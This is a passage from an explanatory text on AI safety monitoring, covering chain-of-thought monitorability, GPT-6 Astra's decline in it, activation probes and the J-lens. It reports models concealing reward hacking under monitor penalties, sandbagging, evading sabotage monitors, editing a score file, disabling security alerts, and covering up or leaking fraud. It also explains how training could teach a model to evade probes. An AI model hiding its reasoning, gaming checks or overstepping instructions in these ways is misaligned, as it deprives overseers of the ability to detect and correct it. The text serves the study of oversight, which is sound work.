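Models write down thoughts like these partly because they can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each token. On a hard problem, a model has to write out intermediate results and read them back, and a monitor can then read them too. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, the researcher Tomek Korbak gives this need as one of two reasons to expect readable reasoning.

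A model also has little incentive to censor its reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that RL scores the final answer and not the reasoning. As a result, nothing the model writes in its reasoning lowers its reward.

Even so, the reasoning may not faithfully record what caused the answer. The shop's agent might have written, "Carriers usually charge by weight and distance, so this formula is sensible." That would be a plausible justification, but not the reason it chose those numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar case. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted the model's answers, while the reasoning gave a rationale that appeared independent of the opinion. The researchers found the influence by comparing many answers with and without the opinion, since reading one answer could not have revealed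 it.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore separates faithfulness (whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer) from monitorability (whether a monitor can use the reasoning to detect dangerous actions). Reasoning can leave out a lot and still be useful to a monitor. If the shop's agent skips half of its arithmetic but mentions that it is fitting the formula to the tests, a monitor can still detect the problem.

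### What happens when training penalizes the reasoning

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. A monitor that read the model's reasoning detected more reward hacking than a monitor that saw only the actions. When the researchers penalized models for reasoning that looked suspicious, the models learned to conceal their intent and kept misbehaving.

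An example with invented numbers for the parcel task illustrates the incentive. An attempt scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The model works out the carrier's rule in 20% of honest attempts. The developer then changes the score of any flagged attempt to 0.

| What the agent does | Average score without the penalty | Chance that the monitor flags it | Average score with the penalty |
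|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.20 | 0% | 0.20 |
| Games the tests and admits it in its reasoning | 1.00 | 95% | 0.05 |
| Games the tests and doesn't mention it | 1.00 | 10% | 0.90 |

The model gains nothing by hiding its gaming unless there is a penalty, which makes open gaming the worst choice and concealed gaming by far the best. The number of flags may fall early in training because the model stops writing the sentences that trigger them, and the developer could easily mistake this for success. Honest work is the best choice only if the monitor also catches more than 80% of concealed gaming, which a monitor that relies on admissions cannot do.

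The remedy is to leave the monitor's verdict out of the reward. The monitor reads each attempt afterwards and reports to people, but the tests alone set the score. Both kinds of gaming then score 1 again. As Pachocki explains, a model trained only on outcomes gains no reward by keeping bad intentions out of its reasoning.

The drawback is that training keeps rewarding the gaming. In the example, gaming earns five times as much as honest work, so the model will game more and more while the developer watches. To prevent this, the developer has to stop the run or repair the task, here by testing many more parcels. Repairs take staff time, and some tasks have no reliable test.

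Throwing out the flagged attempts has much the same flaw as the penalty. Open gaming no longer affects training, but concealed attempts still score 1, so training reinforces them. Better tests avoid this problem because a wrong price fails regardless of what the agent wrote in its reasoning. A developer who keeps changing the training until the monitor stops flagging attempts may still select the model that conceals gaming best. It would be sensible to keep a second monitor that is not used in those decisions.

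OpenAI says it aims to avoid putting strong optimization pressure directly on chains of thought. It also hid the raw reasoning of o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, from users. According to Pachocki, this was mainly to protect the reasoning from such pressure in the long term. If customers could read the raw reasoning, the company would have a commercial reason to train the model to make it more presentable.

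Training can also put pressure on the reasoning by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several possible routes, including a grader that sees the reasoning by mistake. Because the same model writes the reasoning and the graded answer, habits that training instills in the answer may also spread to the reasoning. The study examines rewards that favor something other than what the developer wanted, and finds that they too can make reasoning harder to monitor. A developer therefore needs to check what each grader can see, and can't rely on a general policy of not grading the reasoning.

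### How researchers score monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a suite of 13 evaluations of three types, covering 24 task environments. In each evaluation, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. The researchers already know the right answer.

| Type | What the researchers set up | What the monitor must infer |
|---|---|---|
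| Intervention | The same question with and without a change, such as a hint | Whether the change influenced the answer |
| Process | A problem with few valid solutions, which human experts list in advance | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome property | A task where researchers can reliably check for some property, such as a gamed test | Whether the model's behavior has that property |

The main score multiplies the monitor's success on the two kinds of case:

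g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

Suppose the monitor reads 100 gamed attempts and 100 honest ones. If it flags 90 of the gamed attempts and 20 of the honest ones, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. The score does not depend on how rare misconduct is, so it is useful for comparing models, but it cannot be used to predict how many false alarms reach the people on duty.

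Interventions need extra care because a hint often doesn't change the model's answer, which leaves the monitor no influence to find. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same score, counts only interventions that change the model's output in at least 5% of cases.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a newer score from a benchmark called MonitorBench, which adjusts for the size of the hint's effect:

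score = share of successful runs that the monitor attributes to the hint ÷ minimum share that the hint must have caused, up to a maximum of 1

If 50 of 100 runs succeed without a hint and 80 of 100 succeed with one, the hint must account for at least 30 of the 80 successes, or 37.5%. A monitor that flags 24 of the 80 as due to the hint, or 30%, scores 0.30 ÷ 0.375 = 0.8. This scoring is fairer than expecting the monitor to flag all 80. But a monitor that did flag all 80 would get a perfect score, so a builder should report false alarms alongside the score.

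On OpenAI's suite, monitors that read the reasoning did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and answers. The main exception to the generally good results was a test of sycophancy (changing behavior to please the user), where the reasoning revealed little. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and larger monitors that spent more time on the problem did better, especially when they could read the reasoning.

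To study model size, OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and gave each the same RL tasks. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. This makes sense because a larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and one did not fit the trend, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

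At that time, reinforcement learning did not seem to make models' reasoning harder to monitor. Across two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. OpenAI warned that two runs were too few to rule out a decline at larger scales. As late as March 2026, it described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

### From a warning to a measured decline

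About 40 researchers had warned in July 2025 that this might not last. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it. They recommended combining this kind of monitoring with other safeguards, since it misses some misbehavior even when it works. Pachocki was a co-author, along with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They agreed on this advice even though a competitor that ignored it might gain a cheaper or more capable model.

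GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first OpenAI model to show a large measured decline in how well monitors can detect a model's behavior from its reasoning. Its system card describes the decline as a "substantial decrease". Astra scored below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. A monitor that could see everything also did worse on Astra in most cases, although one that saw only actions did better.

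Most of the gap arises because Astra writes shorter reasoning, and more often almost none, which leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length, the gap largely closed in several environments, but it remained in the health questions with a patient's opinion and in a test of destructive actions. Customers, however, will usually choose a reasoning-effort setting rather than a length. At the medium setting, Astra writes much less than Sol and scores lower in almost every environment.

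Some differences also came from errors by the monitor or the grader. Sol sometimes got a worse score because its honest reasoning looked suspicious. Astra was more likely to describe gaming a test in neutral terms where Sol called it a bypass. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment. A builder would need to read some of the underlying cases to judge whether a score change means the model has become more or less honest.

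OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured abilities that could make monitoring harder. In one test, a model must solve a problem while following an instruction about its reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase letters. A model that can do this has some control over what a monitor will read. Another test measures how hard a math problem a model can solve without written reasoning. The result is given as the time a human would need for problems that the model solves 50% of the time.

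| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning, at lengths of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed such instructions in a separate test (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Math problem solved half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate underperformance that a reasoning monitor caught when the model was under instructions to hide it (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

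AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the math problems in training, which would inflate the 30.9-minute figure. An outside group got a similar result with different tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes, and a wider range of eight minutes to an hour because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. The group's earlier median forecast was that models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

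A model's control over its reasoning suggests what it might be able to hide, but this is a less direct warning sign than tests with a real monitor, which show whether the model succeeds. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares 12 models and finds that the relationship between control and monitorability depends on the instruction and the evaluation. Inc. Russia also reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control were no better at avoiding a monitor.

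### What monitors still catch

In OpenAI's direct tests, results depended on what the monitor could read and what it was designed to catch. Researchers told Astra to sabotage a simulated copy of OpenAI's services without getting caught. Astra was much better than Sol at evading a monitor that read only the reasoning, but it almost never evaded one that also read its actions and was tuned to catch as much as possible. OpenAI's production monitoring system did worse than this monitor and sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority, which pages the security team.

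In another test, researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When researchers also told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every successful attack. Actions are strong evidence here because breaking into a system is hard to mistake for anything else.

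Sandbagging, deliberately doing badly on a test, leaves no such evidence. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model couldn't solve the problem or chose not to. On a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when researchers told them to. The general first-layer reviewer in OpenAI's production system caught almost none of this in either model, even with the full record. A specialized monitor caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging from the reasoning alone, so the reasoning contained evidence that the general reviewer missed. Builders should therefore run specialized monitors during tests whose results decide whether a model is safe to release. Even specialized monitors may fail with Astra, and OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging by that model.

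Researchers gave Astra math problems to solve secretly during programming work. The problems were difficult enough that Astra needed written reasoning to solve them, and a monitor with access to everything always detected the secret work. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely limited to misconduct that a model can carry out without written reasoning.

Mowshowitz, in *Astra is hard to monitor*, thinks this inference goes too far. A task may require written reasoning without requiring any that looks incriminating, just as a conspirator who knows the police will read his notebook can still use it for train times and leave out the plot. The monitor in the math test was also looking specifically for secret mathematics. The objection is logically sound, so the test sets no firm limit on what a model can hide. But the test does show that some long calculations remain visible, so the written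 reasoning still has some value.

Mowshowitz also objects to the system card's statement that further declines of this kind would soon leave OpenAI with much less confidence in its monitors. He thinks the company should have less confidence already. He quotes Korbak, who worked on the problem at OpenAI and is more confident. Korbak wrote that the monitors the company uses in practice see both reasoning and actions and still work reliably. The results support Korbak's view on conspicuous sabotage and Mowshowitz's on sandbagging.

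OpenAI argues more broadly that researchers had to tell Astra to misbehave or hide in most of these tests, and that without such instructions Astra respects restrictions more often than Sol. But part of the evidence for Astra's better behavior comes from monitors that read its reasoning. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, such a monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. If the monitor were half as likely to catch misbehavior in Astra as in Sol, it would raise half as many flags for Astra even if both models behaved the same way. OpenAI also has some evidence from the models' actions, which avoids this problem.

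### The dispute over the cause

Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which brings training pressure closer to the reasoning they want to leave unsupervised. Second, models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, improved pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down.

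Critics suspected a change in Astra's design. Two days before its release, The Information reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth. A standard model passes each token through its layers once, but recurrent depth repeats some of the layers several times before the model writes anything, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*. In some studies this cut computing costs by 50% to 90%, but the extra steps produce no text for a monitor to read. With enough of them, a model might need almost no written reasoning.

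Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, pointed out that the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. According to The Next Web, Greenblatt and Pachocki had both signed the 2025 warning.

Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that monitorability was falling for reasons unrelated to architecture. His reply reassured some critics about Astra, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, still worried that other companies might go further. The dispute is therefore partly about precedent, which Pachocki's reply about OpenAI's own models cannot settle.

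Mowshowitz accepts that Astra uses only a little recurrent depth but doubts that greater capability explains the rest. Based on earlier models, he would have expected Astra to manage math problems of five to nine minutes without written reasoning, not 30. He also notes that OpenAI's earlier research found that RL reduced models' control over their reasoning, while Astra's control increased during RL. OpenAI confirms this reversal and is fairly confident that no grader put significant direct pressure on the reasoning. It is quite confident that architecture does not explain the greater control.

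OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, gives a more detailed answer. It finds that models with lower perplexity after pretraining (those that predict text better) can do more without written reasoning. Some architectural changes have the same effect. RL and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that monitoring through written reasoning will become harder as models improve.

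The study supports much of Pachocki's account, but also part of the critics' case. OpenAI's September statement ruled out architecture only as the reason Astra controls its reasoning better. The November study shows that architecture can reduce a model's need for written reasoning. Developers can avoid a risky architecture or fix a leaking grader, but they can't avoid the link with perplexity without giving up some capability, because better prediction is the purpose of pretraining. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit general AI progress. In some tests, the decline has continued with GPT-6.2 Astra.

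### Keeping the reasoning useful

A developer can get more readable reasoning by running a smaller model for longer. OpenAI calls the extra cost a monitorability tax. It may be justified for work where a hidden mistake would do serious damage, such as changes to a security system, but not for routine office tasks. OpenAI measured the trade-off only on mathematics, science and programming, and did not count the extra waiting time. A simpler option is to set a minimum amount of reasoning, since Astra is hardest to monitor when it writes little. OpenAI has no plans to offer a setting that turns off Astra's reasoning.

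After a model finishes a task, a monitor can also ask whether it used a hint or did anything questionable, then read the reasoning the model writes before it replies. In OpenAI's early experiments this improved detection, especially when the original reasoning was short. Reading only the reply helped less, because models revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user. A developer could save money by asking these questions only in suspicious sessions. The experiments used older models, though, so the results may not carry over to newer ones. When researchers asked Astra to make its reasoning easier to monitor in a programming test, it didn't seem able to.

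Outside organizations have a further problem because they can't see the raw reasoning and must rely on summaries. In AISI's long cybersecurity simulations, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. Before a company relies on summaries to monitor its own agents, it should measure how often it receives them and have the monitor treat a missing summary as missing evidence.

OpenAI has published data and code from its evaluation suite and promised to report monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models as long as this kind of monitoring remains important to its safety strategy. It says it will not accept further declines in monitorability beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that alignment generalizes, but it has not named the limit. Kokotajlo wants an industry-wide standard with technical specifications. Such a standard would have to specify the tasks, the monitor and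 the reasoning settings, because otherwise a developer could report a good score by choosing a longer reasoning setting than its customers use.

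## Monitoring a model through its internal activations

GPT-6 Astra sometimes writes almost no reasoning before it acts, which leaves little text for a monitor to check. But the developer can still record the intermediate results the model computes while producing its answer.

For each token it reads or writes, a language model keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand. The list passes through dozens of layers, and each changes the numbers. An activation vector, or activation, is the list for one token at one layer. As Gurnee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, at the first layer the list holds little more than the token's identity, and by the last layer it is enough to predict the next token. In between, it carries information the model has computed, such as whether a piece of code contains a bug. A person usually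 can't read this information from any single number, so a monitor has to learn which combinations of numbers accompany the behavior it is meant to detect.

### From an activation to a score

The simplest monitor of this kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

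Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is the constant and σ is the logistic function. The developer trains the probe on labeled examples, adjusting w and b until harmful examples score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 3), and the trained probe has weights w = (1, 0.5, 0.5) and bias b = −1. The total is 2 − 0.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 2, and the score is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Another request produces h = (0, 1, 0.5), for a total of −0.25 and a score of about 0.44. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the first request. Its score does not mean an 88% chance of harm, because harmful requests are usually much rarer in real traffic than in the training examples.

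The developer can move the threshold without retraining the probe. In this invented test, the probe scores 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests.

| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged (recall) | Harmless requests flagged (false-positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 (50%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| 0.5 | 80 (80%) | 50 (5%) |
| 0.2 | 95 (95%) | 200 (20%) |

A high threshold makes sense if every flag blocks a user, and a low one if a flag only triggers a closer check. Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with AUROC, the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A builder should also check recall at an acceptable false-positive rate, since a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful examples at that rate.

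### Building a probe

Someone building an activation probe first needs a behavior that people can label consistently. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The stakes are a property of the situation, which a reader can usually judge from the text.

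The examples must differ in the behavior and in as little else as possible. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write high-stakes and low-stakes requests, the requests relied too much on particular words, so a probe trained on them might have learned the vocabulary instead of the stakes. The researchers then had GPT-4o invent situations first and write requests for them in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They discarded ambiguous cases, along with examples that a simple word-counting program could classify from words such as "minor" or "trivial". Harmless examples should also include near misses, which for a probe that detects cyberattacks might be requests to explain a famous data breach or to check one's own code for flaws.

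To choose a layer, the builder can train probes at several depths and compare them on examples held back from training. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Middle layers are a common choice because early ones contain little beyond the words themselves and late ones mostly reflect the model's prediction of the next word.

The probe scores every token, but the monitor has to make one decision about the whole text. Averaging the scores uses the whole text. Taking the maximum can catch a single harmful sentence but makes the result depend on the most extreme token. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, probes that used every token generally did best, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on its full context.

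The last step is to test the probe on data unlike its training examples. McKenzie and colleagues used six outside datasets, including medical records, mental health conversations and tool-use tasks. Adding just 32 labeled examples from the intended setting to the training data improved the results. Someone building a probe for hospital messages should therefore label a few dozen of them before collecting thousands more synthetic examples.

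### Cost and accuracy

A probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. A model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations for each token it processes, and a linear probe on 8,000 activations adds about 16,000. Monitoring with a second model of the same size would add another 140 billion per token, nearly nine million times as many as the probe.

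McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes use about a millionth as much computation as text monitors of similar accuracy. The probes matched the AUROC of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best text monitor. Both would probably do worse on ordinary traffic, because the researchers removed ambiguous cases from the test data. They conclude that neither is good enough to be used alone when a false alarm directly affects a user.

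McKenzie and colleagues also tried a staged design, as in Anthropic's biology classifier and OpenAI's layered monitor. They ran a text monitor on the cases where the probe's scores were least certain, then averaged the two scores. This improved results even when the text monitor was less accurate than the probe.

Probes take little compute to run, but they have practical drawbacks. A developer has to retrain and retest them for each new model, since the same activations can mean something different in another model. A company that uses a model through another company's service usually can't see the model's activations. A probe also gives a score without an explanation, so an investigator still needs the transcript.

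### Long prompts and disguised attacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. The study covers only what users send to the model, so it does not show how well probes detect misbehavior that begins partway through an agent's work.

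The probes, most of which were trained only on short prompts, performed poorly on long ones. The researchers tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted almost entirely of harmless code. A harmful request of 200 tokens makes up about 0.02% of such a prompt, so it barely changes a score averaged over all the tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of the attacks.

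Taking the maximum causes the opposite problem, because longer prompts have more chances to set off a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would set off a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. In the study, one probe that used maximum scores caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

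The researchers' solution was to average scores over windows of ten tokens and use the highest average. A single odd token then has less influence, while a short harmful passage still stands out. The table compares this probe with other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor that reads the text. The disguised attacks are harmful requests that another model rewrote as part of a story.

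| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks over several turns missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Probe using the highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
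| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts also fixed the length problem, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Text monitors can also perform poorly on long prompts. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks.

The window probe missed about twice as many multi-turn and disguised attacks as Flash did. But it missed only 2.4% of attacks that used existing jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash, and raised fewer false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. A builder can't choose between them without knowing what traffic to expect.

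Kramár and colleagues combined each monitor's error rates into one score, counting false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Lower is better, and Flash scored 2.04%, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21%, and one of their probes 2.50%, although they write that this probe outperforms every language model they tested. The margins of error are wide, so the results are best read as showing that good probes come close to strong text monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

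The best arrangement again used both the probe and Flash. The probe classified the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the prompts, to Flash. The combined error was lower than that of either alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt, although the margins of error again overlap. Unlike Anthropic's biology probe, which only passes cases on, a probe in this design can block a request without a further check, so its upper threshold needs particularly careful testing.

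### Reading activations without labeled examples

A probe tests only for the behavior in its training examples, and may pick up information that the model stores but never uses. Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model's internal numbers represent and how they affect its behavior. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, that needs no labeled examples and turns an activation into a ranked list of words.

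The lens estimates how a small change in an activation would alter the model's chance of producing each word, either immediately or later in the text. The effect depends on context, so the researchers averaged it over 1,000 texts, which gave them one matrix for each layer. To read an activation h, they calculate:

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

J is the averaged matrix, norm rescales the result, W is the model's table for converting final-layer numbers into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked words are those the activation makes the model more likely to say, even if it never says them.

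Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) shows that the words in the lens can affect the answer. When Claude completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the lens, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. If the researchers replace the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answers 6 instead of 8.

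Internal activations can help when behavior has more than one explanation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test that gave the model fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had deployed unsafe models. The model left these results out of its answer and reported invented research progress instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model read the results, which suggests that the model treated them as an attempt to manipulate it. From the text alone, the omission could have looked like an attempt to protect the company. The lens evidence makes the omission easier to understand, but the model's answer was still false.

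In the audit before Claude Opus 4.6's release, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. Anyone reading the transcript could have found the edit, but the lens provided evidence that the edit was not an honest mistake.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lens on a model that other researchers had trained to game programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens often showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the model's answers, but almost never did for a normal model. The words already appeared when the model had only been trained on documents about gaming tests, before RL taught it to game them. They may therefore partly reflect those documents rather than an intention to deceive.

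A monitor that raised an alarm at every suspicious word would have the same weakness. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed "leverage" and "threatening", yet the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed the patterns for words like these two, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The lens helped reveal that some of the model's good behavior depended on recognizing the test, which the researchers could not have measured from the original 180 answers alone.

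These are selected cases, so they don't show how many false alarms the lens would raise in a million ordinary sessions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes reproducing a small example on an open model, but outsiders can't repeat the audits of Claude's internal states. The lens also works one token at a time, so a plan with no short name may not show up clearly. Gurnee and colleagues consider it a useful addition to an audit but do not claim it is sufficient for monitoring.

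### Whether activations are harder to falsify

Activations can be expected to be harder to falsify than text, mainly because a model that leaves a plan out of its written reasoning must still compute something in order to act. Activations may also carry the meaning of text that a separate monitor can't read. Kramár and colleagues cite research by Youstra and others in which probes defended better than language models against attacks written in cipher.

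Experiments on suppression offer some support. Gurnee and colleagues told a model to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model copied the sentence perfectly, but in nearly every trial across 40 concepts, the forbidden concept was still among the top five words in the lens. The instruction partly worked with other prompts. Claude can also fill its internal states with irrelevant content when asked, for example by concentrating on citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting. Its control is imperfect, but developers should measure this ability in each new model, as OpenAI and AISI do for written reasoning.

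A well-practiced behavior may not appear in the lens. The patterns the lens detects account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in those patterns, Claude named French as the language of a Spanish passage but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers warn that misconduct could become similarly automatic if training reinforced it often enough.

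Training could also teach a model to evade a probe. In the three-number example, the activation (2, −1, 3) scored 0.88. Suppose the developer penalizes high scores and the model learns to produce (−1, −1, 3) instead. The total falls to −1 and the score to 0.27. If the later layers use only the third number to carry out the harmful behavior, that behavior continues unchanged. A real activation has thousands of numbers, so a model has many ways to store information that a particular probe does not detect. A probe may be easier to train against than a text monitor, because the training procedure can calculate exactly how to change each number to lower the score.

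The precautions for chain-of-thought monitors therefore apply to probes too. The separate monitor the developer holds in reserve could be a second probe at another layer.

Training can change what a monitor detects even if the monitor isn't used in training. After safety training, the model that gamed programming tasks showed fewer deception-related words in the lens and behaved well in chat, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent. The drop in these words partly reflected a real improvement, so it is not evidence that the model learned to hide. But a developer who looked only at the word count could have concluded that the training worked better than it did.

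In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles whenever someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. Its average dishonesty score in uninterrupted tests, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the ethics-related patterns that the training had added, the score rose to 0.22. The internal change and the better behavior occurred together, which makes the lens more credible. Because training can change these internal patterns, developers have to recheck a monitor of internal states after every major stage of training.

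### The shortage of verified deception

Researchers have built probes for deception, but measuring their recall requires examples in which a model is definitely deceiving someone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that the field lacks such examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal. A false statement alone does not show strategic deception, because the model may be wrong or simply repeating a learned response.

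In one example, a model summarized loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the pair for favoring certain nationalities and penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavored countries more critically, so the monitor missed the bias. The model might have planned this to mislead the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of harsher wording. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation, for instance by telling the model that nobody was checking the summaries, and see whether its behavior changed.

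Many experiments induce deception by putting a model in a fictional scenario and encouraging it to lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that this is enough to label the model's responses deceptive, because it may be playing a character without trying to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so an answer that contradicts an earlier one may still be honest. A probe that perfectly separates transcripts labeled deceptive from those labeled honest could therefore be detecting fiction or unusual instructions instead of deception.

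Some workarounds are still useful. Researchers can label statements that a model makes but treats as false, without deciding why it made them, although they still need evidence of what it treats as true. They can also train a model to deceive, which gives them more control over the examples, but the model may learn only a simple reflex. Examples of deception from real use are more convincing evidence, but they are harder to collect and verify.

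Labels can also come from models' written reasoning, which Smith and colleagues considered a sound source for the models of 2025. Astra's shorter reasoning makes this source less dependable. The main reason to want a probe is to detect deception that doesn't appear in written reasoning, and a probe trained on deception stated there may miss it.

For now, a builder can get more trustworthy labels by choosing a narrower target than deception. Server records can show whether an agent ran the tests it reported as passed. A probe trained on those cases might also flag honest mistakes, but the builder could measure how many false reports it caught and have a reviewer check flagged reports against the records.

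## Training a model to behave as intended and testing whether it does

Better training leaves less misconduct for a monitor to catch. Pachocki's division of alignment into goals and values is useful here because a model can be aligned in one and not the other.

In a case OpenAI reports, a user told one of the company's agents not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and turned off security alerts. This is mainly a failure of goal alignment, because the agent was following an instruction but misread what the user wanted.

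Value alignment can fail even when the model understands what the user wants. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which a founder closing his startup asked GPT-5.5 to tidy a spreadsheet. One line recorded a $35,000 payment to the founder, and the model replaced it with a vague entry about reserves. In another run, GPT-5.5 recognized the fraud, passed details from the founder's laptop to a lawyer and warned investors after he had told it to stop. Openly refusing to help would have avoided both the cover-up and the leak.

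Pachocki concedes that the boundary is blurry, since a model can't pursue a goal well without inferring the intentions and values behind it. But goal alignment is easier to measure, because a tester can often say exactly whose instructions the model should follow. One example is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%, so about one-eighteenth as many succeeded. Testers have no comparable standard for how a model should act when its instructions conflict with somebody else's interests.

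### Rewarding good conduct

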